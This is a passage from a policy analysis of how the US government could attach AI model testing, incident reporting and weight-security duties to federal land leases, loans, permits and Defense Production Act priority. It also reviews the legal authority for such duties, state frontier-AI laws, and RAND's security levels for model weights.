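| 1-gigawatt site: federal land that opens six months later than a private site | $650 million | −6 | None | −$3.9 billion |

The last two rows are closest to what Washington is offering. Developers on the nine Army bases that the government recently opened to data centers have to arrange their own power, as they do on the Energy Department's sites (Udinmwen 2026, *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*). They must also be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails. A lab that takes such a site still pays for its turbines, so the land is worth taking only if it saves time.

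If a month is worth $8 billion, as Holbrook and colleagues' estimate implies, a two-month lead is worth more than $16 billion and the price of the turbines hardly matters. But some conditions also cost more. A lab that had to take a model off the market and had nothing else to sell from that gigawatt would lose $8 billion of income a month. A security plan or outside testing that did not delay release would cost far less.

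Getting power sooner may not bring a site's opening forward by the same amount. The Information reports that data centers have also run late because of water-cooling systems, local approvals and the work of getting chips running. The lab must also allow for the chance that the government won't deliver. If it puts that chance at 50%, a benefit of $1.5 billion is worth at most $750 million.

### Private land and gas turbines

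A developer's main alternative to government help is to buy private land and generate power there. In March 2025, Elon Musk's xAI bought a warehouse in Memphis for its Colossus 2 data center. According to SemiAnalysis, the site had about 200 megawatts of cooling capacity within six months, while Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took 15 months to reach that much at their site.

Other companies have followed xAI in generating their own power. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 gigawatts of binding orders for on-site power equipment for AI data centers, about 20 of them placed in the second quarter of 2026. In September, OpenAI was about to open a 1.4-gigawatt off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, with more than 500 gas engines. Anthropic's main Texas campus will have over 1.5 gigawatts of off-grid generation.

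Most of this equipment is not running yet. Holbrook and colleagues expect on-site plants to power only about 3 gigawatts of American data center capacity by the end of 2026. Slow permits have forced some large projects to switch to cleaner fuel cells at short notice, and pipelines have arrived late. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, writing in June, thought that on-site gas worked well for hundreds of megawatts but would be difficult for the largest campuses, partly because contractors had little experience at that scale. Judging by their orders, the labs seem more confident. Most operators still want a grid connection eventually, because grid power is usually cheaper and more reliable.

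A lab that has not yet ordered equipment has a weaker alternative to government help than one that has. Pandey and colleagues reported waits of 18 to 36 months for turbines derived from jet engines and 15 to 24 months for gas engines. An air permit could take a year or more even in fast states such as Texas. xAI shortened the wait by renting truck-mounted turbines. Supply is also growing, with the number of manufacturers that have data center orders of several hundred megawatts rising from 12 to 22 in a year. Two labs offered the same help in the same month could therefore differ greatly in how much they need it.

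### States that want the data centers

Labs can also choose which state decides on their permits. Colossus 2 is in Tennessee, a few hundred meters from the Mississippi border, and an xAI affiliate bought a former power station site across the border for its turbines. Mississippi let the turbines run for up to 12 months as "temporary" units without an air permit. In March 2026, the state's permit board unanimously approved a permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant with 41 turbines. Opponents are challenging the temporary exemption in federal court.

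The federal government has some influence over this option because the Environmental Protection Agency sets the air-quality standards that states apply in their permits. In most cases, a simple gas turbine plant that could emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant a year must go through a full review, with air-quality modeling and public comment, which can add years. Below that threshold, states have more freedom to issue permits quickly.

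States also compete with money. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that typical state tax incentives are worth $338 million to a 100-megawatt data center, nearly as much as avoiding a six-month delay.

### The Gulf and other countries

Before the war with Iran, the United Arab Emirates was slightly more attractive than the United States in the Carnegie model. A typical project there took about 22 months from approval to first operation, compared with 24 in the United States, and the finished data center was worth 3.5% more. The Emirati government can tell state-owned utilities to put AI projects first.

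The war weakened that option. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. By one estimate, the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that an Emirati site would be worth 1.7% less than an American one if the war delayed a project by six months and raised costs moderately, and 7.8% less in a longer war. A lab building there would also need American export licenses for its chips, as G42 did, so it could not avoid conditions entirely.

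Labs can also build in other countries. Adding a year to American projects would drop the United States from second to fifth of the ten countries in the model, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. If conditions that cost as much as a year's delay applied to every American site, they could therefore drive some data centers abroad. If they applied only to sites with federal help, a lab would more likely refuse the help and build in Texas than go abroad.

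### Where the largest campuses are

Epoch AI ranks the Anthropic-Amazon campus in Indiana ahead of Colossus 2 (about 946 megawatts) and OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas (about 824 megawatts). The five campuses with the largest planned capacity are the Indiana site, Colossus 2, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, OpenAI's Stargate in New Mexico and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana. None of these six campuses, each in a different state, is on a site that the Energy Department has offered.

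It is harder to say how many needed federal finance. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe the wealthiest public technology companies as the main financiers of the buildout, and estimate that the biggest American ones will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. A federal loan may have helped a utility or power plant that supplies them, but companies with that much money would gain little from a federal loan unless it also got them power sooner.

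Federal sites are behind private ones. In July 2026, the Energy Department chose the investment firm Brookfield to develop a $100 billion campus at Paducah, Kentucky, with a 1.8-gigawatt data center and a new gas plant beside it. According to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026), the department expects construction to finish in 2031. Parts of the campus may open earlier. Epoch AI projects that the five largest planned campuses will all be complete by 2028, and Colossus 2 reached its present size about 20 months after the purchase of its warehouse. On this record, the labs have not needed federal land to build quickly.

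### Local opposition and grid queues

That could change if private sites become harder to get. Polls show data centers are unpopular. Legislators have proposed bills to block new ones in Virginia, which already has many, and in Georgia and Oklahoma, where regulation is light. Cities and counties are considering similar measures. Phillips-Robins and colleagues doubt that the broadest proposals will pass, but expect opposition to keep growing. They attribute the speed of American construction partly to developers' freedom to build in friendly states, so each state that turns against data centers makes building without the government's help less attractive.

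Federal land gains value as this happens, because a developer there can avoid state and local zoning. Anthropic lists drawn-out zoning among the most common reasons that energy projects fail. If a hostile county would delay a private site by a year, a federal site that opened on time would save 12 months instead of two, which is worth $7.8 billion for the 1-gigawatt data center in the table. The Trump administration is offering federal land partly to overcome local opposition, according to SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026). But a project on federal land can still need state approval. At Paducah, state utility regulators have to approve the agreement to supply power.

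Federal reviews can also take years. *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025), a response to the Energy Department's plans from the Washington think tank CNAS, argued that the land would be most useful with faster permits. It recommended setting clear rules on environmental review from the start to reduce the risk of lawsuits.

Long waits to connect to the grid also make a fast connection more valuable. A new data center in the United States typically waits one to three years, and up to seven in northern Virginia, according to figures that Phillips-Robins and colleagues collected. In *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) calculate that the American grid will have no spare capacity for large new customers by 2027. They also describe utilities that promise a data center 500 megawatts in 2027, then delay it until 2029, often without paying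 a penalty. A lab might therefore value a firm date as well as an early one.

The government would struggle to provide that date. By the same estimate, the power industry will add less than 10 gigawatts of gas plants a year in 2026 and 2027, and large transformers take years to arrive. Where the grid is full, moving one data center up the queue pushes another customer back. As the queue grows, a lab would give more for a place at the front, but the government would find it harder to offer one.

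### Why the government should bargain before construction

A lab needs the government most before construction begins. According to Anthropic, a company must generally have every permit and approval by then, except for the grid connection. In 2025, Anthropic expected a gigawatt-scale data center to take up to two years to build, so a site meant to open by 2028 needed its approvals by 2026.

Once the lab has its land and permits, the government can no longer withhold them to get new promises. Taking them back would mean closing a data center that employs people, pays taxes and serves customers. When Mississippi's board considered xAI's permanent power plant, turbines were already running at the site. The board may have approved the plant on its merits, but refusing would have meant cutting off power to a data center in use.

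Spending also weakens the lab's position in one respect, because the lab cannot move the buildings. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that a government can more easily regulate, inspect and negotiate with a company that has sunk capital in its territory. A legislature could therefore impose new duties after construction more easily than an agency could obtain them by agreement. A lab that foresees this has a reason to accept a contract before it spends, if it trusts the government to keep to the terms.

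The main exception is the grid connection, which can arrive after the building is finished, when the lab may already have tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips. Without turbines, a lab in that position loses about $650 million a month for each gigawatt, so it would agree to much more in exchange for a connection than it would have before construction. Most labs would have ordered turbines to avoid this.

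Labs also return to the government when they expand. Companies replace chips and servers every three to six years, often with equipment that needs more power, and the Anthropic-Amazon campus in Indiana is due to nearly double its capacity by 2028. At Savannah River, Amentum is negotiating a phased lease, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). If the Energy Department made each phase depend on the company's conduct in the previous one, it would still have something to offer after the first buildings opened.

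## Choosing a form of help that can lawfully carry conditions

Federal agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them, so an official who grants a lab land or electricity can attach conditions concerning its AI models only if a statute allows it. A president cannot create that authority by order. Executive Order 14318 tells agencies to act "consistent with applicable law" and lists the land statutes they should use. Those statutes differ considerably in how much an agency may demand.

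### Why a landlord can ask for more than a permitting office

An agency that leases out land or lends money is parting with something the government owns. The Supreme Court held in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940) that the government, like a private business, can choose whom it buys from and on what terms. Congress usually gives officials similar freedom in leasing and lending statutes, which let them negotiate deals that serve a broad purpose, such as the national defense. Officials can also move fairly quickly, because the Administrative Procedure Act exempts public property, loans, grants and contracts from the usual requirement that agencies publish a proposed rule and invite comments.

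A permitting office decides whether a company may do something on its own land, using criteria set by statute. An applicant that meets the criteria can generally expect a permit. Under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), courts set aside an agency's decision as arbitrary if the agency "relied on factors which Congress has not intended it to consider." An official who refused an air permit for an AI lab's turbines because the lab's latest model could write malware would lose in court.

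Broad wording in a regulatory statute gives an agency less power to impose conditions than one might expect. The Federal Power Commission, which regulated electricity in the "public interest," received a petition in the 1970s to ban job discrimination by the utilities it oversaw. In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the phrase was "not a broad license to promote the general public welfare." It covered the statute's purposes, mainly plentiful electricity at fair prices. A request that the same regulator supervise AI models would probably fail for the same reason.

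The government also faces limits on the conditions it can set as a landlord or buyer. In 2021, President Biden required federal contractors to have their staff vaccinated against COVID-19, relying on a statute about economical and efficient government purchasing. Three federal appeals courts ruled against the mandate because they thought the statute did not authorize it. A fourth upheld it, though that ruling no longer stands. A lease term about AI models therefore needs a purpose that the leasing statute recognizes, most obviously national security.

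### Federal land

Two statutes let the Energy Department lease out property. The first, 42 U.S.C. 2201, is part of the Atomic Energy Act and covers property the department holds for its nuclear work. The second, 42 U.S.C. 7256, gives the department a general power to sign contracts and leases, and a specific power to lease unneeded land at sites it is closing or reconfiguring. Under the specific power, the secretary sets the terms he or she "considers appropriate to promote national security or the public interest."

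A duty to let the government check whether a model could help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon fits that wording well, particularly for a department that runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. Leases under the specific power last up to ten years, with an option to renew for longer if the secretary finds that this would serve the same purposes. The department could make renewal depend on how the company has behaved.

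Developers already make promises to the department about other things. At the department's Portsmouth project in Ohio, SB Energy and SoftBank plan 10 gigawatts of data centers and 10 gigawatts of new generation, at least 9.2 gigawatts of it from gas. SB Energy has committed to cover $4.2 billion of transmission work instead of passing the cost on to other customers, according to Data Center Frontier's *Build Fast, Pay Your Way* (2026).

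The military services lease land under 10 U.S.C. 2667 through what they call enhanced use leases. A service secretary can lease out land that the service does not currently need, on terms the secretary considers good for the national defense or the public interest. The tenant must pay at least fair market value, in cash or in kind. A data center would need a lease longer than five years, which the secretary can grant only after finding that the longer term serves the national defense or the public interest.

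By default, an enhanced use lease must also let the secretary revoke it at any time, though the secretary can leave that power out on a similar finding. Banks are unlikely to finance a building worth billions of dollars on land that the Army can take back at will, so a data center developer will ask for the exception. The secretary could give up the general power but keep the right to revoke the lease if the developer breaches named security and testing duties.

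Public land is a weaker basis for imposing AI safety conditions. The Interior Department manages it under the Federal Land Policy and Management Act (43 U.S.C. 1701 et seq.). The department grants rights of way for power lines, pipelines and power plants, and can suspend or end one if the holder breaks a condition. But the permitted conditions mostly concern the environment, federal property, nearby residents and the public interest in the land that the line crosses. AI training at a data center served by the line has little to do with any of these. The department could instead lease the data center's site under its broader power to regulate the use of public land, though a court might still object that safety conditions fall outside the act's purpose of managing land.

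Congress could remove the doubt. AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* points out that the Constitution's Property Clause gives Congress full authority over federal land. The institute, which is critical of the AI industry, wants Congress to reserve data centers there for publicly owned research and to bar their use for weapons research, predictive policing and immigration enforcement. The labs could not accept public ownership, so this would end the bargain. But the proposal goes well beyond limits on water and noise to control what the computers are used for, and Congress could use the same power to require model testing.

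AI Now also recommends that developers on federal land pay the equivalent of the property and sales taxes they are exempt from there. The exemption saves developers money, on top of any time a federal site saves them, but the state and county lose that revenue.

### Loans, grants and tax credits

The Energy Department can guarantee loans for energy projects under Title XVII of the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The energy secretary sets the terms after consulting the Treasury and must find a reasonable prospect of repayment. The borrower is usually a utility or a power plant developer, which has no frontier model to submit for testing. To impose safety conditions on the lab that buys the power, the department would have to make the guarantee depend on a separate contract with that lab.

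Loan conditions are also harder to justify when they don't help ensure repayment. A lender can easily justify requiring a security plan, because theft or sabotage could ruin the project that has to repay the loan. A duty to hold back a dangerous model makes repayment less likely, so the department would have to defend it on other grounds.

Agencies have asked grant applicants for things only loosely connected to the funded project. Under the CHIPS and Science Act, the Commerce Department told chip makers seeking more than $150 million to submit a plan for their workers' child care, though the statute required only commitments to invest in workers and communities. No comparable sum is available to AI labs, however. The financial support offered under Executive Order 14318 depends on money from Congress, and any existing program that agencies use to provide it must follow its own statute.

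Tax credits leave even less room for added conditions. A company that meets the tests in the tax code gets the credit, and the Treasury cannot add a test of its own. Congress would have to write the safety duty into the code.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 authorizes the president to require suppliers to fill some orders before others, and to allocate scarce materials "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary or appropriate for the national defense. The largest maker of gas turbines has reportedly sold out beyond 2030, so a place at the front of its queue could be worth as much to a lab as a fast grid connection. The Institute for Progress proposed using the act to relieve the turbine shortage and speed up permits.

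The president could offer this priority only to labs that sign a contract on testing and security. The statute gives him wide discretion, and the labs would be free to refuse. But other buyers, such as utilities, would get their turbines later.

Section 708 of the act deals with the fear that a lab will fall behind if it accepts a duty alone. Once the president finds a direct threat to the national defense, companies can work out a voluntary agreement with government approval, and those that follow it have a defense against antitrust suits. The leading labs could all promise the same testing before release without fear that a court would treat the promise as collusion, though no lab would have to join.

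In an October 2023 order, President Biden used the act's information-gathering powers to require labs to report on the training and safety testing of their most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Priority for equipment is also weak leverage, because the government has nothing left to withhold once the turbines arrive. In addition, Congress has to renew most of the act every few years.

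### Environmental permits

The Army Corps of Engineers rules on applications to fill wetlands under section 404 of the Clean Water Act, and states certify under section 401 that a federally permitted project will meet water quality standards. Like the agencies that issue air permits, each decides only on the pollution or habitat its statute covers.

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major federal actions, but it only governs how they gather information. A lab's models would be part of that study only if they counted as an environmental effect. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court held that an agency reviewing a railway did not have to study the oil drilling and refining that the railway might encourage. Model releases are even less directly connected to a building permit than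 drilling and refining are to a railway.

Faster permitting also gives the government little room to attach safety conditions. In April 2026, a data center in Richmond, Virginia, owned by the developer QTS, became the first to join FAST-41, a federal program that sets coordinated timetables for complicated projects. Data Center Frontier notes that the program leaves every legal requirement in place. Projects qualify because of features such as size and complexity, so the program's officials would have trouble excluding a lab over its safety record.

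Under a general permit, a developer that meets standard terms can build without negotiating its own permit, which removes an opportunity to seek safety commitments. Executive Order 14318 told the Army to consider a nationwide wetlands permit of this kind for data centers.

### Grid connections

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can give labs faster grid connections, which they badly want. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked it to consider regulating how customers using more than 20 megawatts connect to interstate transmission lines, which it had largely left to states and utilities. Under Wright's proposal, large customers would pay for the grid upgrades they needed, and those that let the grid operator cut their supply in a shortage would have their connection requests studied faster.

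The commission said in April 2026 that it would act on this large-load rulemaking by June. It had already told PJM, the country's largest grid operator, to write rules for data centers built beside power plants. It had also approved a large-customer scheme proposed by SPP, which runs much of the grid in the central states.

Those conditions all concern the grid, as the Federal Power Act requires. Under the act, the commission must keep rates just and reasonable, and utilities may not give any customer an undue preference. A customer that agrees to switch off during a heat wave makes the grid easier to run, so the commission has a good reason to move it up the queue. That reason does not extend to a customer that agrees to let the government test its chatbot, because the testing does not help the grid.

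The commission does approve cybersecurity standards for the power system. These might require a data center to secure equipment that an attacker could use to disrupt the grid, but they would not cover its model weights.

### States and counties

State legislatures can attach conditions more freely than federal agencies because they do not need a grant of power from Congress. A legislature could require any company that takes its data center tax break to submit its models for testing, and could reclaim the tax if the company refused. These tax breaks can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and states often spread them over many years, so the threat to stop them would last. But a company could choose a state that required less, and few states have staff who can test a frontier model.

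Federal law can also override a state's conditions. Wisconsin once refused to buy from companies that had repeatedly violated federal labor law. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down the policy because the state was using its purchases to regulate labor relations, which Congress had reserved to federal authorities. If Congress set a national rule for AI models, courts might strike down state tax conditions on the same subject for a similar reason.

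County zoning boards and state siting boards have less freedom than legislatures to impose conditions. They deal with traffic, noise, water and neighboring land, and are the most constrained by the constitutional limits on conditions.

### What the Constitution forbids

Under the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, the government may not make people give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit, even one that it could refuse them outright. The Supreme Court applies the doctrine strictly when a permit for private land comes with a demand for property:

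- In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), officials would let a family build a larger beach house only if the public could walk across their beach. The officials' stated concern was that the house would block the view from the road. The Court required an "essential nexus," or real connection, between the condition and the harm.
- In *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), a city wanted a shop owner who was expanding her store to give up land for drainage and a bicycle path. The Court added that the demand must be roughly proportional to the project's effects.
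- In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), a Florida agency refused a wetlands permit after the owner declined to pay for work on public land miles away. The Court held that the same tests apply to demands for money and to permits that officials refuse.
- In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), a man had to pay a $23,420 traffic fee to put a manufactured home on his land. The Court held that conditions set by legislatures get no exemption. It did not decide whether a fee on a whole class of projects must be tailored to each one.

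A county's requirement that a lab pay into an AI safety fund before building on land the lab owns would probably fail the first test, because the building does not cause the harm that the fund addresses. A testing duty is harder to classify because it takes neither land nor money. The lab might argue that mandatory access to its weights takes its trade secrets, which the Court treated as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the government data to get its pesticides approved. The Court found no taking where the company had submitted data knowing how the government could use it, because the company had received a valuable benefit in return.

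In *Nollan*, the Court distinguished *Monsanto* by reasoning that building on one's own land is not a government benefit. A lease of federal land plainly is a government benefit, so requiring access to a model as a condition of a lease looks like the exchange in *Monsanto*. Requiring it as a condition of a zoning permit looks more like the demand for beach access in *Nollan*.

The limit on conditions about speech also applies to leases and grants. A 2003 law required groups that took federal money to fight AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the requirement. The government could decide what its money paid for, but it could not "leverage funding to regulate speech outside the contours of the program itself." A lease that required a lab to state publicly that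 AI might cause human extinction would run into this rule, and one that controlled what the company's models said about politics might too. A duty to report security breaches at the site would be much safer legally.

### The same clause in a lease and in a water permit

Suppose the government wants a lab to accept this clause: "The company shall give CAISI access to any model trained at the site 30 days before release, and shall not release the model sooner."

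To put a safety clause in an Energy Department lease, the secretary would rely on the power to set terms that promote national security, and would record why models trained at the site could threaten it. The clause covers work done on the government's land, which keeps it close to the purpose of the lease. The lab chose to bid and would know the terms before it spent anything, so it could hardly claim surprise later.

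The lab's best argument would be that releasing a model is a form of publication and that the clause gives the government a veto over speech, even if only for 30 days. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects the release of a model. A useful precedent for the government is *Snepp v. United States* (1980), in which a former CIA officer published a book without submitting it for review as he had agreed to do. The Supreme Court enforced the agreement and gave the government his profits. The case is only partly comparable because Snepp, unlike a lab, had access to state secrets, but it shows that a person can make a binding agreement to submit to government review before publication.

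The clause would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge if it covered every model the company trained anywhere, because it would lose its connection to the site and the lease would start to look like the AIDS funding rule. But a lab could avoid a clause limited to the site by doing its final training elsewhere. The drafter could make that harder by covering any model trained, stored or run at the site.

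Suppose instead that the lab needs a permit from the Army Corps to fill four acres of wetland on its own property, and the Corps adds the clause to that permit. Under the Corps' own regulations, conditions must be "directly related to the impacts of the proposal" and appropriate to the scale of those impacts. Filling a wetland affects fish, floods and water quality, but it has no effect on whether a model can help someone design a virus.

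The Corps could reply that its regulations also list safety and the welfare of the people among the public interest factors it weighs. But the *NAACP* decision suggests that a court would read those words in light of the Clean Water Act's purposes. The lab would probably win if it challenged the clause, but it might well have accepted it to avoid delay, leaving the Corps with a promise it could not safely enforce.

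### The permitting law of December 2026

Congress has just changed several of these statutes through the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which passed the Senate 62 to 33 and the House 249 to 176. President Trump signed it on 3 December 2026, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026). The law speeds up permits for energy and other projects and leaves less room for conditions, mainly by making them hard to add later.

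Section 1401 limits what agencies can do to a federal permit or authorization once a company has it. In *The Managers' Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, the environmental lawyer David Bookbinder (2026) quotes the early November version, which barred agencies from any new action to revoke, suspend, reopen or "materially alter" an authorization in effect on or after 6 November 2026. He argues that an agency would risk billions of dollars in penalties if it could not prove that an exception covered its action. Earthjustice's *Guide to the Impacts of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026), also written before the final text, notes that the provision protects all kinds of projects, although its drafters probably had canceled wind farms in mind.

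Supporters read the section more narrowly. The advocacy group C2ES Action (2026) commissioned a memo on the Senate's final text from the law firm Arnold & Porter. The firm points to an exception for actions "taken pursuant to any applicable law or regulation," and argues that inspecting a project or enforcing a permit's existing terms does not normally modify the permit. It also thinks many penalties would not interfere with a project's construction or operation. Although a supporter of the bill commissioned the memo, its distinction between changing a permit and enforcing it is sensible, and courts have reason to adopt it because otherwise any permit holder could ignore the permit's conditions.

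If courts treat a lease as a federal authorization, the next administration could not simply add model testing to the leases that the Energy Department is now negotiating. Lavelle (2026) reports in *Data center impact hotly contested in federal permitting fight* that opponents of the law feared this kind of result. A department that wants testing would therefore have to put it in the original lease, along with a procedure for updating the tests and the consequences for breach. Fines would be safer than termination, because termination is among the actions that section 1401 names.

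Section 1401 could also make it easier for the government and a lab to reach a bargain. A lab values the government's help less if the next president might take it back, as Trump did with Biden's site program. If section 1401 protects the lab's land and permits, the lab has reason to promise more in return.

The law speeds up permits for everyone, so faster permits are a weaker incentive for a lab to accept safety conditions. According to Bookbinder, courts reviewing a flawed NEPA study can now only send it back to the agency while the project goes ahead. A state that refuses a water certification must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that no reasonable condition would have made the project acceptable. Some water permits now last ten years instead of five, so agencies will renew them half as often and have fewer chances to ask for anything new. A lab that already has a workable private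 site will need the government less.

BAAJA does impose one large condition on data centers by requiring them to pay for their power. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports an estimate that they would contribute about $55 billion to transmission over ten years, roughly $35 billion more than under the earlier policy. Utilities will also have to report their electricity sales to data centers separately.

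Even this condition may come to cover fewer data centers. On the day of the signing, the Senate passed a follow-up bill, S. 5848, that would exempt data centers used mainly for communications services. Earthjustice's lawyers warn that the exemption might cover cloud computing and AI services (Johnson, 2026, *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole*). The bill would also let FERC condition transmission permits on restoring the land afterward. If FERC needs explicit authority from Congress for a condition that ordinary, its existing statutes are very unlikely to give it power over AI models.

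### Ranking the forms of help

The ranking below puts legal authority first because, however much a lab wants a form of help, it is useless for this purpose if the government cannot lawfully attach duties about models to it. The next criteria are how much the help is worth to a lab and how long the government keeps some leverage over the company.

| Rank | Form of help | Value to a lab | Authority for a duty about models | Durability |
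|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Energy Department lease | Modest, unless private sites face long delays | Strong: terms may serve national security | Good if the lease contains the duty from the start; renewal gives a second chance |
| 2 | Military enhanced use lease | Modest, as above | Strong: terms may serve the national defense | Good, especially if the service keeps a right to revoke for breach |
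| 3 | Defense Production Act priority for turbines and transformers | High for a lab without equipment on order | Fairly strong, but untested for this use | Poor once the equipment arrives |
| 4 | State tax relief | Moderate | Strong if the legislature writes the duty; federal law could override it | Good where the relief is annual |
| 5 | Federal loan or guarantee | Low for the richest companies, higher for smaller developers | Moderate: easier for security than for halting a model | Good until the borrower repays |
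| 6 | Lease or right of way on public land | Modest | Doubtful without a new statute | Good, if the duty is valid |
| 7 | Grid connection through FERC rules | Very high | Almost none | Poor after connection |
| 8 | Environmental permit or local zoning approval | High where approval is slow | Almost none | Poor: a court could strike the condition out |

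## Which obligations to ask for, and from which company

An Energy Department lease can lawfully include obligations about AI models, but each one makes the site less valuable to the lab, so an official has to choose among them. The main options are protecting model weights to a specified security level, giving government testers access to models, reporting incidents by a deadline, following the lab's own safety framework, halting at a defined danger threshold, and disclosing investors.

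Four questions help in choosing which obligations to ask for. Can someone outside the company see a breach? Can the company comply by its own efforts? Is there a standard a court could use to decide whether it has complied? Does the law already require the same thing? If it does, the government would be using its leverage to get something the company already has to do.

### What state law already requires

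California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of its duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version in March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It requires the same safety frameworks and transparency reports as California's law (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The other New York details below come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, Davis Polk,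 and JD Supra, which reported the fines the state planned when the governor first signed the act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one and comply with it | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred |
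| Ownership | No duty to disclose | Privately held developers disclose their owners |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |

Illinois's SB 315 became law in July 2026 and takes effect at the start of 2027. It resembles California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but it also requires large developers to undergo outside audits every year from 2028. No other state requires this, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the enacted law does not. The final RAISE Act also omits them, according to MultiState's *New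 York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

A bargain could add a good deal to these laws. Under SB 53, the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a lab's best model, the lab would have no duty to report the theft under that heading until someone got hurt. The fines are also small. Each month's delay in opening a 1-gigawatt site costs $650 million, so a $1 million fine equals the cost of a little over an hour's delay.

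A carelessly written federal contract could weaken the state rules. SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a lease required a lab to report incidents only to the Energy Department, the lab could argue that it no longer had to report them to California. A sentence in the lease preserving the lab's duties under state law would prevent this.

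The government could also offer to spare labs some paperwork. California can accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own if the federal one is at least as strict, and New York can approve federal alternatives too. California's provision covers laws, regulations and guidance but not contracts, so CAISI would have to publish its reporting rules as guidance, which the lease could then refer to.

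### Protecting model weights to a named security level

The usual vocabulary for this duty comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier labs, and drew up benchmark measures for each level. Each level also includes the measures for the levels below it.

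| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures | Federal standard on RAND's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs | None specific to weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews | NIST's framework for secure software development |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software, two independent layers of defense | NIST SP 800-171 and, once in place, level 3 of the Pentagon's contractor certification (CMMC) |
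| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers | FedRAMP High, the strictest baseline for federal cloud services |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers | Protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence |

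A federal certificate is only one item on the list for its security level, so holding FedRAMP High does not by itself put a lab at SL4. CMMC and FedRAMP are designed to protect government information, and neither covers risks specific to model weights, such as an employee with legitimate access copying them.

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) point out in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* that labs can offer models to agencies through approved cloud services without applying the full set of controls to the systems on which they develop those models. A clause that only required FedRAMP High could therefore leave a lab's next model on uncertified computers, so the clause has to name the systems that train and store weights.

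RAND's definitions are poor contract language for a different reason. SL4 requires a system that can "likely thwart" most standard operations by leading state hackers, and nobody could prove in court that a lab fell short of that unless its weights had already been stolen. RAND also says its benchmarks are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

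The individual measures are much easier to enforce. For example, an inspector can test a hardware limit on outgoing data. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the only cable out of the room can carry 1 megabyte a second, that is enough for more than 150,000 words of text a second, but a thief would need about 23 days of uninterrupted transmission to copy the weights. RAND's experts disagreed about this measure too, and some thought it ineffective and very disruptive to legitimate work, so the lab should have a chance to propose something equivalent.

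Mitch and colleagues suggest a mixture of this kind for a compulsory federal scheme, with fixed controls up to about SL3 and, above that, required results that each lab can achieve in its own way. They cite a former chemical plant security program that let plants use alternative measures if these achieved the same protection. The starting point should be realistic. In September 2024, Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company met SL3, so a lease that demanded SL4 from its first day would probably put the tenant in breach immediately.

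### Building for the highest level

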